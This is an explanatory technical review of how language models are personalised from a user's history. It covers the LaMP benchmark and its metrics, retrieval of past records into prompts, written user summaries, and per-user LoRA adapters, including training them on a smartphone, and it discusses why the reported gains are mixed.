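# Personalising language models from user history: prompts, adapters and why the gains are mixed

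## What it means to personalise a language model from a user's history

Personalising a language model means changing its output for a given input according to who the user is. The model usually draws on the user's history, which is the posts, reviews, ratings or conversations that person has left, in time order where the dates are known. A general model learns from text by many people and, without information about who is asking, treats the same request from two users in the same way, even if they would want different answers.

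Suppose two people each want a tag for the same film, and the model sees only a short description of it: two brothers run a struggling funeral parlour and start killing people to get more customers. The permitted tags include "dark comedy" and "violence". The first user has tagged sixty films and uses "dark comedy" whenever people die in absurd ways. The second has tagged about as many but goes by what is on the screen, and so tags the same sort of film "violence". Both tags fit the description, so the model has to use each user's history to choose between them. The histories also contain cruder information that can improve its guess, such as which tags each person uses often and which they never use.

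Many requests, such as a question about the boiling point of water, have the same right answer for everyone. For other requests, the survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes the right answers for one user as a small subset of the good answers, and notes that two users' subsets may not overlap. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) treats personalisation as an extra layer on top of an ordinary language task. For example, a headline has to fit the article before it can sound like the journalist.

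### The definition, and what it leaves out

An ordinary language model estimates p(y | x), the probability of each possible answer y given a request x, while a personalised one estimates p(y | x, H), where H is the user's history. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) states the aim as finding the most probable answer given both the request and the user's data. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark that most work in this area uses, takes H to be a list of pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), each a past input with the output the user wrote or approved. Real histories often lack half of each pair. A person's old tweets, for instance, are outputs without inputs.

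When a model is trained on real users' film tags, it learns what the tags mean, what form the answer should take and which tags are common. These are the same for everybody, so the improvement they bring is task adaptation rather than personalisation. Zhang and colleagues warn that "not all fine-tuning equates to personalization". *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal models on phones, reports separate results for the two steps in a movie-tagging test on 19 users with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model of about four billion weights. Before any further training, the model chose the user's own tag for 34.3% of films. Training on 1,013 films tagged by 30 other people raised this to 46.7%, and further training on each user's own films raised it to 61.2%. About 12 of the 27 percentage points gained therefore came from other people's data, and comparing only the first and last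 figures would overstate the effect of the users' own histories. Some of the remaining 14.5 points may also come from extra practice at tagging, so some researchers run a wrong-user control, which replaces the user's history with another person's.

Many systems train in two stages, first for the task and then for each user. The method in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) first trains on data pooled from all users and merges the result into the model before personalising it. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) use only data from people outside the test group for the task stage, so that the target users' preferences don't influence it. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) explains that the division also has a practical purpose. The task stage needs data that no single phone holds but can run once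 on a server, while the per-user stage can stay on the device.

The definition also excludes matching a demographic group, as when a system knows only that a user is a 50-year-old doctor and writes as it would for other 50-year-old doctors. Zhang and colleagues count this as a coarser kind of personalisation, useful for people who have left few records, and Liu and colleagues also include age, gender and occupation in user data. But a history is a different kind of evidence, because the two people in the film example could share an age, a job and a city and still tag differently. Inferring one person's taste from a group average is an instance of the ecological fallacy.

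There are three ways to personalise a model from a user's history. A system can add some of the history to the prompt, alongside the request, without changing the model's weights. It can train a small set of added weights on the history, which keeps the prompt short. Or developers can group the training data by author, so that the model learns to use a person's earlier texts when it predicts the next one.

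### Next-word prediction, fine-tuning and LoRA

All of these routes act on one operation. A language model takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(y | x, H) = p(y₁ | x, H) × p(y₂ | x, H, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, H, y₁, y₂) × …

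Putting a user's history in the prompt changes these probabilities because the model predicts each token from all the text before it. Training changes them by adjusting the weights, the numbers the model uses to compute a prediction from that text. The training program runs the model on real text, checks how much probability it gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Fine-tuning continues this process from an already trained model, using a smaller, chosen set of texts. For movie tagging, the program supplies the description and trains the model to predict only the tag. Fine-tuning can also use a history without input-output pairs. For tasks such as tweet writing, Tan and colleagues trained the model on the user's past texts unchanged, with each token predicted from the ones before it.

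Full fine-tuning changes every weight and so leaves behind a complete new copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, reckoned that 100 adapted copies of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, would take up about 35 terabytes. At that rate one copy per user is out of the question. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of the weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

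W + BA

where W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same shape as W, so the sum makes sense. Training changes only A and B. It starts with B at zero, which means that the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

A GPT-3 matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 holds 150,994,944 weights. With a rank of 4, B and A hold 12,288 × 4 numbers each, or 98,304 together, which is one for every 1,536 in the original. But BA cannot represent every change to W, because at rank 4 it can shift the output along only four directions, whatever the input. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a trained model needs few directions, and in their tests LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better. Those tests covered adaptation to tasks, so they don't show whether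 one person's habits also fit into a few directions.

Adapters of that rank on two of the matrices in each attention layer shrank the file stored for each adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models then need one copy of the original and a hundred small files, about 354 gigabytes in all. The phone adapters of Chen and colleagues are also 35 megabytes. They use rank 16 throughout the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which adds 17.4 million weights, about 1% of the model. An operator can add BA into W so that the model runs as fast as the original, then subtract it to switch to someone else's adapter. Merging is awkward when many people use one model at once, because a merged model carries only one person's adapter.

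### The LaMP benchmark

Much of the published evidence on these methods comes from LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark with seven tasks. Each entry consists of an input, the output a real person produced, and a history of that person's other records. In three tasks the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, and in the other four it writes a short text. The last column of the table gives the average number of records per history, first for the benchmark's split by user and then for its split by time.

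| Task | Request | Expected answer | History | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1, citation identification | A paper by the user and two candidate references | The reference the user cited | Titles and abstracts of the user's papers | 91 / 84 |
| LaMP-2M, movie tagging | A film description | One of 15 tags | Descriptions with the user's tags | 159 / 87 |
| LaMP-3, product rating | A review by the user | One to five stars | Reviews with their stars | 188 / 185 |
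| LaMP-4, news headlines | An article | The journalist's headline | Articles with headlines | 287 / 205 |
| LaMP-5, scholarly titles | An abstract | The author's title | Abstracts with titles | 90 / 88 |
| LaMP-6, email subjects | An email | The sender's subject line | Emails with subject lines | 81 / 56 |
| LaMP-7, tweet paraphrasing | A tweet in ChatGPT's rewording | The user's original tweet | The user's other tweets | 18 / 16 |

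In the citation task, the wrong candidate is a paper that one of the user's co-authors cited, so both options tend to be in roughly the right field. In product rating, the model reads the review itself, which usually reveals the score, and the user's history can add little beyond how generously they tend to rate. Salemi and colleagues concede that most real reviews already include a star rating. The email corpus is not public, and recent papers such as *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) report on the other six tasks.

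Task 2 exists in two versions. Originally, the task was to choose one of 15 categories for a news article, given a journalist's history. Salemi and colleagues replaced this with movie tagging, but the old data are still on the benchmark's website and researchers still use them. Tan and colleagues and *Matryoshka Pilot* (2024) call the news task LaMP-2N and the movie task LaMP-2M. Without a suffix, "LaMP-2" can mean either task. It refers to movie tagging in *Less Is Personal* (2026) and to news categorisation in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* by Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026).

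Chen and colleagues noticed that several entries in the movie data can belong to one person. When they merged entries that shared more than half their records, 50 users remained, of whom 20 had at least 92 films. One of the 20 had 3,190 films, more than the other 19 combined, and they left that person out of the main results. A movie-tagging score over hundreds of entries may therefore describe a few dozen people.

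LaMP divides its data in two ways. In the split by user, nobody in the training data appears in the test data, so the score measures performance on new people, though the system still receives their histories at test time. In the split by time, each person's latest records become the test questions and the older ones become the history. This is closer to how a phone or a mailbox works, but it lets a system learn about particular people during training and use that knowledge in the test. In LaMP-2N, Romanova and colleagues found that all 323 validation users were also in the training file. The movie release has no usable dates, so Chen and colleagues divided each person's films at random, and their 61.2% result does not measure how well earlier tags predict later ones. Because the organisers hold back the test sets, papers such as *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) report scores on the validation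 sets.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the user's own. It can make a model look better than it is when one answer dominates. Romanova and colleagues report that naming the most common category every time in LaMP-2N scores 47.6%. For each category, F1 combines how often the model was right when it named the category with the share of true cases it found. Averaging over categories gives rare and common ones equal weight, which makes it harder to score well by favouring the common ones. For star ratings the main measure is mean absolute error, the average distance in stars between the prediction and the true rating, so lower is better. An error of 0.25 could mean that one review in four is off by a single star. Root mean squared error, which often appears beside it, squares the distances before averaging and so gives large misses more weight.

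LaMP scores its writing tasks with ROUGE, which measures how much a generated text overlaps with the one the user wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Suppose a journalist's headline was "Senate passes budget after long night". The flat "Senate passes budget after debate" gets 0.73 out of 1 on ROUGE-1. "Budget clears Senate at dawn" may well be closer to the journalist's style, but it gets 0.36 on ROUGE-1 and only 0.18 on ROUGE-L, because its two shared words come in the opposite order.

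ROUGE reflects the user only through that one reference text. It doesn't measure whether the user would have been as happy with other words, or whether the tone is right. It also can't separate a gain in style from a gain in names and topic words that the history made easier to guess. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that the common text metrics leave the user out, and say they kept to short texts largely because these are easier to score. Comparing scores between tasks is also of little use. In their tests of FlanT5-base, a model with 250 million weights fine-tuned on each task, ROUGE-1 without any history was 0.153 for headlines and 0.418 for scholarly titles.

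### Before LaMP

Search engines and recommender systems adapted to individuals long before chatbots did, and the Netflix Challenge drew many academics to the problem with its public data. Earlier language systems often gave each user either a small model of their own or a vector, which is a short list of numbers fed into a shared model. Wuebker and colleagues built compact personal models for machine translation in 2018. Liu and colleagues describe two systems from 2021. UserAdapter learned a short prefix of numbers for each user and kept the rest of the model frozen, while UserIdentifier marked each person's text with a fixed identifier, without training any weights for individual users. In 2022, Soni and colleagues trained a language model on Facebook and Twitter users' posts.

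Before LaMP, personalisation research on language had concentrated on dialogue, and some of the data came from crowd workers writing as assigned personas because real conversations were lacking. LaMP supplied tasks made from what people had actually written, tagged and rated. Its developers considered fine-tuning a model for every user but judged the computing and storage too expensive for services with millions or billions of users, so they built systems that personalise the prompt instead.

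## Putting the history into the prompt

User-centric prompting adds part of the user's history, or a summary of it, to the prompt. It works even with commercial models that developers can reach only through the prompt, and a new record can affect the next answer. However, the model has to process the extra text with every request. A history of several hundred reviews may not fit into the prompt, and if it does, irrelevant records can keep the model from using the relevant ones. Most systems therefore select a few records or summarise many.

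### From stored records to a finished prompt

The system that Salemi and colleagues built for LaMP stores the user's records, turns each request into a search query, ranks the records against that query and inserts the best few into the prompt. The language model then generates its answer from

φ(x, R(q(x), H, k))

where x and H are again the request and the history, q(x) is the query, R is the retriever, which returns the k best records, and φ is the function that assembles the prompt. The query is simply the request without its standard instructions, so in movie tagging it is the film description.

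Take the user who tags films "dark comedy" whenever people die in absurd ways, and the request to tag the film about the two brothers with the funeral parlour. Suppose the history includes these records, with the newest last:

| Film description | User's tag |
|---|---|
| Two sisters poison the lodgers in their boarding house and bury them in the cellar. | dark comedy |
| An undertaker falls in love with a widow at her husband's funeral. | romance |
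| A soldier wakes up alone on an abandoned space station. | sci-fi |

If k is 2 and the retriever returns the first two records, the finished prompt reads:

> the tag for the movie: "Two sisters poison the lodgers in their boarding house and bury them in the cellar." is "dark comedy", and the tag for the movie: "An undertaker falls in love with a widow at her husband's funeral." is "romance". Which of the 15 tags fits this film? Description: Two brothers run a struggling funeral parlour and start killing people to get more customers.

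The wording around each record comes from LaMP, but the films and the closing question are made up. The prompt contains no instruction to imitate the user, so the model has to pick up the pattern from the examples.

The FlanT5 models in these 2023 tests were limited to 512 tokens. Salemi and colleagues reserved 256 for the request and split the rest equally among the records, so with four records, each got 64. If a record was too long, the program cut the description and kept the tag, title or star rating.

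### Ways to choose the records

BM25, a standard search formula, ranks records by the words they share with the query. It gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less for each further repetition of a word, and lowers the scores of long records. In the example, BM25 would probably rank the undertaker record first because of the word "funeral", although that record doesn't show how the user tags murders.

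An embedding model compares meanings. Contriever, the one used in most of these tests, turns the query and each record into vectors. The system multiplies the query's vector by each record's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A higher total means a closer match. This method could find the record about the poisoning sisters, whose description shares only very common words with the request. A third option, recency, selects the newest records regardless of the request, which here means the one about the space station.

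Without any history, a fine-tuned FlanT5-base identified the right citation in 51.8% of cases, close to guessing. Adding one record from the user's history to the prompt raised this to 59.8% when the record was picked at random, 64.9% when BM25 chose it and 68.8% when Contriever did. BM25 did better than Contriever on scholarly titles and email subjects. In the split by time, the user's newest paper was about as useful for citations as the one Contriever chose (69.1% against 68.8%), perhaps because researchers keep citing the literature of their current project.

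Salemi and colleagues also tried fusion-in-decoder, a method that gets around the space limit. It pairs each record with the request, encodes each pair separately, and combines the results only when the model writes its answer. With 16 records, it tagged movies with 64.2% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for the best ordinary prompt. It did worse than an ordinary prompt on the writing tasks, and it works only with models that have a separate encoder and that developers can train.

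### How large the gains are

Retrieved records improved LaMP scores by an average of 23.5% for the fine-tuned FlanT5-base and 12.2% for FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-weight model with no task training. The gains varied widely by task. With the best ordinary prompts in the split by user, FlanT5-base gained 55% on email subjects and 42% on citations, but 8% on scholarly titles and 4% on tweets. FlanT5-XXL and GPT-3.5, both without fine-tuning, got slightly worse at tweets when the prompt included the user's earlier ones.

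Some of these gains have little to do with the user. For email subjects, a record drawn at random from all users' histories raised ROUGE-1 from 0.379 to 0.473, nearly half the way to the best result of 0.587. In movie tagging, the model without history was a weak baseline. Retrieval raised FlanT5-base from 46.8% to 55.6%, but a support vector machine, an older type of text classifier, reached 60.9% without any history.

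*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to texts that average roughly 90 to 300 tokens. The model completes an email from its subject and opening, writes an abstract from a title and five keywords, writes a product review from a rating and a short summary, or expands the summary of a Reddit post. The paper reports average gains of 30.21% in ROUGE-1 and 47.5% in ROUGE-L. The table shows ROUGE-1 in the split by user, without and with retrieved records, for LLaMA2-7B without fine-tuning and for a fine-tuned FlanT5-base at its best setting.

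| Task | LLaMA2-7B | FlanT5-base, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Email completion | 0.177 → 0.349 (+97%) | 0.175 → 0.313 (+79%) |
| Abstracts | 0.351 → 0.392 (+12%) | 0.367 → 0.368 (+0.4%) |
| Product reviews | 0.277 → 0.287 (+4%) | 0.204 → 0.215 (+6%) |
| Reddit posts | 0.218 → 0.254 (+16%) | 0.169 → 0.179 (+6%) |

Emails account for most of the average gain. Without them, the mean gain in the FlanT5-base column falls from 23% to 4%. One reason may be that people reuse signatures and stock phrases. In the split by time, a random email by the same sender raised LLaMA2's score from 0.183 to 0.272, and a well-chosen one raised it only slightly more, to 0.299. A stranger's email lowered it to 0.173.

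The tiny gain for abstracts suggests that fine-tuning had already taught FlanT5-base most of what it could learn from the records. Adding more records lowered its score, to 0.320 with four abstracts in the prompt, compared with 0.367 with none. GPT-3.5's results on the same task differed between the two data splits. In the split by time, a random abstract from anyone's history raised its score almost as much as abstracts retrieved from the author's own history (0.382 and 0.383, compared with 0.369 with none). In the split by user, only the author's retrieved abstracts raised the score much, from 0.387 to 0.416.

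### Training the retriever on the final answer

A record that resembles the request does not always improve the answer, and there are no labels showing which records would. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024), in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, therefore trained Contriever on the effect that its choices had on the answers of a frozen FlanT5-XXL. The retriever gives each record d a score s(x, d), which the training program turns into a probability:

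p(d | x) = exp(s(x, d)) / Σ exp(s(x, d′))

The sum runs over the 16 records that the untrained retriever ranks highest.

One version uses reinforcement learning. The program draws a record according to these probabilities, puts it in the prompt and compares the model's answer with what the user actually wrote. The reward is that answer's score minus the score the model gets with the record the untrained retriever would have chosen. If the drawn record gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.30 and the untrained retriever's choice gives 0.20, the reward is 0.10, and the retriever becomes more likely to pick the drawn record for similar requests.

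The other version, distillation, tries all 16 records one at a time. It gives each a target probability proportional to exp(score) and trains the retriever to match these targets. If only one of the 16 leads to the right citation, its target is about 15%, against 5.6% for each of the others. Both versions score records one at a time, although the finished system inserts four, so they can't learn that two good records repeat each other.

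In the split by time, training the Contriever retriever by distillation raised citation accuracy from 63.6% to 66.8%, and training it by reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 65.5%. Both methods also reduced the error in star ratings. Neither improved movie-tagging accuracy, and both did slightly worse than the untrained retriever on scholarly titles.

The paper's larger gains came from separate selector models, which chose one of six options for each request (no history, BM25, recency, the untrained Contriever or either of the two trained retrievers). Salemi and colleagues report that these selectors improved results by an average of 15.3% over no history and 5.5% over the best earlier methods. The stronger selector chooses based on the language model's answers under all six options, so each request requires six runs. Some of its advantage may come simply from having several answers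 to choose from. The paper also reports that leaving the history out gave the best result for 8.5% to 18.4% of requests, depending on the task.

### Written summaries of a user

A written summary of a user's whole history can show patterns that a handful of retrieved records cannot, such as how generously the user usually rates. In *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 or Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion weights, write one summary per user in advance. A fine-tuned FlanT5-base then received the stored summary with each request, either alone or with one record found by BM25. Most of the team worked at Amazon's Alexa unit, and the design suits voice assistants, which have to answer quickly, because the summary is written before the user speaks.

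The summaries depended on the task. For citations, the summarising model described a researcher's interests. For headlines, it described a template the journalist's headlines follow. For news categories, it named only the category the journalist wrote in most often, and for ratings, it gave only the scores the user most often gave to good and bad products.

On citations, a GPT-3.5 summary without records scored 73.8%, against 70.9% for four retrieved records. For news categories, the journalist's most frequent category alone raised accuracy from 73.1% to 80.1%, nearly matching the 80.7% achieved with four records. Retrieval did better on headlines, where four records scored 0.188 in ROUGE-1 and a summary with one record scored 0.181. The two approaches performed about equally on scholarly titles and tweets.

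Summaries written without task-specific instructions or training can lose much more. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* compares several kinds of summary with the user's 15 latest records, inserted unchanged. For every column of the table, the answers come from a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned on the task with that column's kind of input. BUMP+ is the paper's method for training a model to write summaries.

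| Task and measure | No history | 15 records | Summary by untrained Qwen3-4B | Summary by Gemini 3 Pro | Summary by BUMP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 53.2% | 80.3% | 65.2% | 78.5% | 80.1% |
| LaMP-2, accuracy | 56.5% | 88.8% | 71.3% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| Ratings, mean error | 0.252 | 0.211 | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.183 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
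| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.463 | 0.486 | 0.494 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.511 | 0.542 | 0.520 | 0.526 | 0.536 |

For citations, the untrained Qwen3-4B's summaries kept less than half of the gain from raw records. BUMP+ kept nearly all of it, but only about four-fifths on headlines and tweets. According to the paper, this is because ROUGE rewards the user's exact phrases, which raw records contain and a description of the user's style leaves out. The main benefit of a good summary is therefore a shorter prompt for every request, since a system can write the summary once and reuse it.

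BUMP trains the summary writer without any task answers. Qwen3-4B writes eight candidate summaries from 15 of a user's records, with the next record held back. An LLM judge, here a frozen copy of the same model, then does two rankings. In the first, it reads a summary and ranks nine records, the held-back one and eight from other people, by how likely this user is to have produced them. In the second, it reads the held-back record and ranks nine users' summaries by how well they fit it.

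Each exercise is scored as 1/log₂(r + 1), where r is the rank of the correct item, so first place scores 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. The reward is the sum of the two scores, minus a penalty for summaries that run too long, and training makes candidate summaries with higher rewards more likely. A vague summary that fits many people could still score well on the first exercise, but it scores poorly on the second because the judge can't tell it from other users' summaries. BUMP+ makes the second exercise harder by including summaries of people with similar histories among the wrong options.

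Training the summary writer directly on the benchmark's answers worked about as well as BUMP+, scoring 79.3% on citations and 0.200 on headlines. The writer therefore didn't need labelled answers for training, although the model that used the summaries still did. Allowing longer summaries helped on some tasks. When the length penalty started at 400 tokens instead of 100, the basic BUMP's citation accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.3%, while headline scores were best when it started at 300 tokens.

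### Deciding when to stop

*Less Is Personal* examines how many raw records each request needs. With a frozen Qwen3.5-9B on six LaMP tasks, adding one record chosen by Contriever made 13.2% of answers worse than they were without history. Adding five records made 23.2% worse, and adding ten made 31.7% worse. Average quality was highest with five records, even though ten used almost twice as many tokens.

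The paper's method, ENOUGH, lets the number vary. Contriever proposes up to 20 records, and a small trained network, the controller, adds them one at a time until it decides to stop, after ten at most. It can also stop before adding any. Only then does the language model run, once. To train the controller, the program tries out many sets of records in advance and values each set as

gain + β × specificity − λ × cost

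The gain is the increase in the average log-probability of the tokens in the user's real answer, compared with a prompt without history. Specificity measures how much more the user's records help than other people's records matched on content, length and relevance to the request. The cost is the number of added tokens, and β and λ are fixed weights. A record that would be a good example for anyone therefore scores lower than one that reveals something about this user. Because the program scores whole sets of records, the controller can also learn that a second, similar record adds little, which the 2024 retriever training could not teach.

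ENOUGH reached 68.6% on citations and 53.9% on movie tags, compared with 64.5% and 49.8% for Contriever's top five records. The history in its prompts averaged 510 tokens, compared with 931 for Contriever. ENOUGH beat the best of eight competing methods on each task by smaller margins of 1.5 points on citations, 1.8 on movie tags and 0.005 in ROUGE-1 on headlines.

The controller's stopping decisions were far from perfect. Forcing it to add one more record improved the set by the controller's own measure in 18.0% of cases and made the answer worse in 16.9%. Forcing it to add three improved the set in 9.9% of cases and made the answer worse in 35.9%.

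The citation score is also well below the 80.3% in the table above, where the model received the 15 latest records without any selection. That model was smaller, but it had been fine-tuned on the task with such records in its prompts. The two tests used different parts of the benchmark, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training a model to use a history can matter more than choosing the records well.

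*Less Is Personal* also tested whether the records had to be the user's own. The user's own records raised the log-probability of the real answer by 0.041 per token. The gain fell to 0.024 with matched records from other users, and to 0.005 with another person's whole set. Those whole sets were also a poorer match in features such as content and length, so the last figure reflects a change of topic as well as a change of person.

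## Training one adapter for each user

A system can train an adapter on a user's whole history instead of choosing or summarising records for the prompt. In 2024, Tan and colleagues built OPPU (One PEFT Per User), which later studies of per-user adapters usually start from. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small number of weights and keeps the rest of the model fixed. OPPU works with several kinds of adapter but uses LoRA by default.

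### How OPPU works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter for the task on data from many other people, and merge it into the model.
2. Freeze the merged model, which all users will share.
3. Give each user a new LoRA adapter and train it on that person's history alone.
4. When the user sends a request, load their adapter on top of the shared model and generate the answer.

The third step looks for the adapter that minimises

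loss(Δ) = − Σ log p(y | x; Θ + Δ)

Here Θ is the frozen weights of the shared model, and Δ is the change that the user's adapter makes to them. The sum is over the pairs (x, y) in the user's history. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that only Δ is trained and all the data come from one person.

For the user who has tagged sixty films, each x is a film description with the list of permitted tags, and each y is the tag the user chose. Tan and colleagues made three passes over each movie history in batches of four, so this user's adapter gets 45 small adjustments. If training works, "dark comedy" becomes more likely for films in which people die in absurd ways. The tags this user favours also become more likely, whatever the film.

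OPPU can be combined with retrieval. Each training prompt then includes a few of the user's records, all from before the one the model is learning to predict. Including later records would train the adapter with information that won't be available when it answers real requests.

Some histories, such as the titles and abstracts in the citation task, don't contain the pairs that this loss requires. In such cases OPPU falls back on next-token prediction over the user's texts:

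loss(Δ) = − Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; Θ + Δ)

An adapter trained this way can learn a person's vocabulary and subjects, but it isn't trained on the task itself. Tan and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing either the description or the tag from each pair in the movie histories. Adapters trained on full pairs raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%, while those trained only on descriptions reached 48.6% and those trained only on tags reached 49.9%. The loss was smaller for scholarly titles, where training on abstracts alone raised ROUGE-1 from 0.476 to 0.497, compared with 0.519 for full pairs.

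### Results for people with long histories

The OPPU tests used Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and adapters of rank 8. In the table, "no history" is the shared model after task training, tested without the user's records. The retrieval columns use four records chosen by BM25 and a shared model trained with such records in its prompts. Ratings show the mean error in stars, so lower is better. The last three rows show ROUGE-1.

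| Task | Records per user | Test questions | No history | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 318 | 123 | 65.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| News categories | 220 | 6,033 | 78.7% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Movie tags | 56 | 3,302 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| Ratings | 960 | 112 | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.223 |
| Headlines | 270 | 6,275 | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.198 | 0.199 |
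| Scholarly titles | 443 | 107 | 0.476 | 0.519 | 0.499 | 0.526 |
| Tweets | 121 | 109 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.562 | 0.581 |

The adapter improved on the model without history in all seven tasks, but retrieval alone did better than the adapter alone in five. Four of the tasks have only about one question per person, so their scores are rough. The adapter's gain on citations was three more correct answers out of 123. On ratings, the total error over 112 reviews fell from 25 stars to 20. News categories and headlines have thousands of questions each, and adding the adapter to retrieval improved the score by only 0.6 percentage points on categories and 0.001 on headlines.

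Movie tagging is therefore the only task with both many questions and a large gain. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) reran OPPU with three random seeds in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*. Compared with the original results, they found a similar rise on movie tags, from 47.0% to 61.9%, and a larger rise on headlines, from 0.186 to 0.216.

All of these results come from unusually active people. For each task, Tan and colleagues tested the 100 users with the longest histories in LaMP's split by time and used everyone else for the task training. They reasoned that someone who wants a private model has to contribute a lot of data. The rating histories averaged 960 reviews, compared with 185 across the benchmark, and the tweet histories averaged 121 tweets, compared with 16. Since a per-user adapter learns about its user only from these records, these users are close to the best case for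 it, and the results are weak evidence of how well it would work for someone who has written a dozen reviews.

Tan and colleagues ran a smaller test on movie tags and tweets, grouping users by history length and taking 20 from each range. OPPU beat the other methods in every range, and the lead of the adapter combined with retrieval grew as histories got longer.

Adapters have a clearer advantage when nothing in the history resembles the request. To simulate this, the researchers kept only the 100 records least similar to each request. With one retrieved record, citation accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 65.9% of the model without history, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%. On scholarly titles, retrieval lost its whole gain, while the adapter kept 0.017 of its 0.043 gain. Retrieval still did better than the adapter on tweets, where even an unrelated tweet shows how its author writes.

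### Retrieval against adapters for ordinary users

For more typical users, per-user adapters improved results very little. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Privacy-Preserving Personalization* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) trained adapters for the test users of all seven LaMP tasks, using FlanT5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights. Compared with the model without history, adapters improved results by an average of 1.07%, retrieval by 14.92%, and the two together by 15.98%. The table shows results for adapters of rank 64, the largest tested, with the same measures as before.

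| Task | No history | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Movie tags | 35.9% | 35.9% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Ratings | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Headlines | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.479 |
| Email subjects | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Tweets | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

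A selector that picks a retrieval method for each request raises the scores in the retrieval column. With plain BM25, retrieval still scored far above the adapters on citations (62.6%) and email subjects (0.412), but slightly below using no history on scholarly titles and tweets.

These adapters had a harder job than OPPU's. To protect privacy, Salemi and Zamani kept other people's data out of each user's model, so there was no task training. Each adapter had to learn both the task and the person's habits from a history of ordinary length. For citations, the adapter learned to write an abstract from a title, which did not prepare it to choose between two references, and the model kept guessing. For tweets, it learned to complete a tweet from its opening words. Too little training is unlikely to explain the weak results, since each adapter made 50 passes over its user's history, compared with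 OPPU's two or three.

Salemi and Zamani's explanation is that most users have too little data. In five of the seven tasks, users with longer histories were more likely to gain from an adapter. Overall, they were less likely to gain from retrieval, perhaps because the right record is harder to find in a long history. The analysis counted only whether each user's score rose or fell, not by how much, and left out users whose score stayed the same. The pattern for adapters didn't hold in the scholarly title task. In that task, 17 of the 18 users whose scores fell after training were not the main author of most papers in their history, so their adapters had largely learned from other people's writing.

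They also suggest that FlanT5 had already seen most of LaMP's public texts before any personal training, so the adapters had less to add. As evidence, they cite the private email corpus, which had the largest gain. But that gain was about 2.4%, close to the 2.3% gain on ratings, which come from public reviews, so the comparison gives this idea little support.

The experiment was expensive. Salemi and Zamani trained 37,560 adapters, which took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time and filled about 18 terabytes.

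### Training adapters on a phone

An adapter keeps a user's history private only if the training takes place somewhere private. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* tested whether an iPhone 17 Pro could train rank-8 adapters for SmolLM3-3B, with the model's weights compressed to four bits each. Training on 405 product reviews took 1.7 hours and about half a battery charge. With 987 reviews, the phone started fully charged but shut down after 1,640 of 2,961 training steps. Heat roughly halved the training speed within about half an hour, and pausing to let the phone cool made the whole run slower. The app had to stay open with the screen on because iOS did not let it use the graphics processor in the background.

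To find out what the adapters were worth, the researchers followed OPPU's procedure with its long-history users. They ran the main comparison on a server, and both sides of it had the same task training and one retrieved record in the prompt. Per-user adapters raised movie tagging from 36.1% to 48.8%. Most other tasks changed little:

- News categories rose from 80.5% to 81.1%, and headlines from 0.158 to 0.159 in ROUGE-1.
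- The mean error on ratings fell from 0.223 to 0.205 stars, with about one question per user.
- Citation accuracy stayed at 63.4% over all questions.
- Scholarly titles and tweets got slightly worse.

Adapters trained and run on the phone gave nearly the same result for movies, a rise from 36.6% to 48.6%. The movie histories were short, with a median of 36 records, and the median training time was three minutes.

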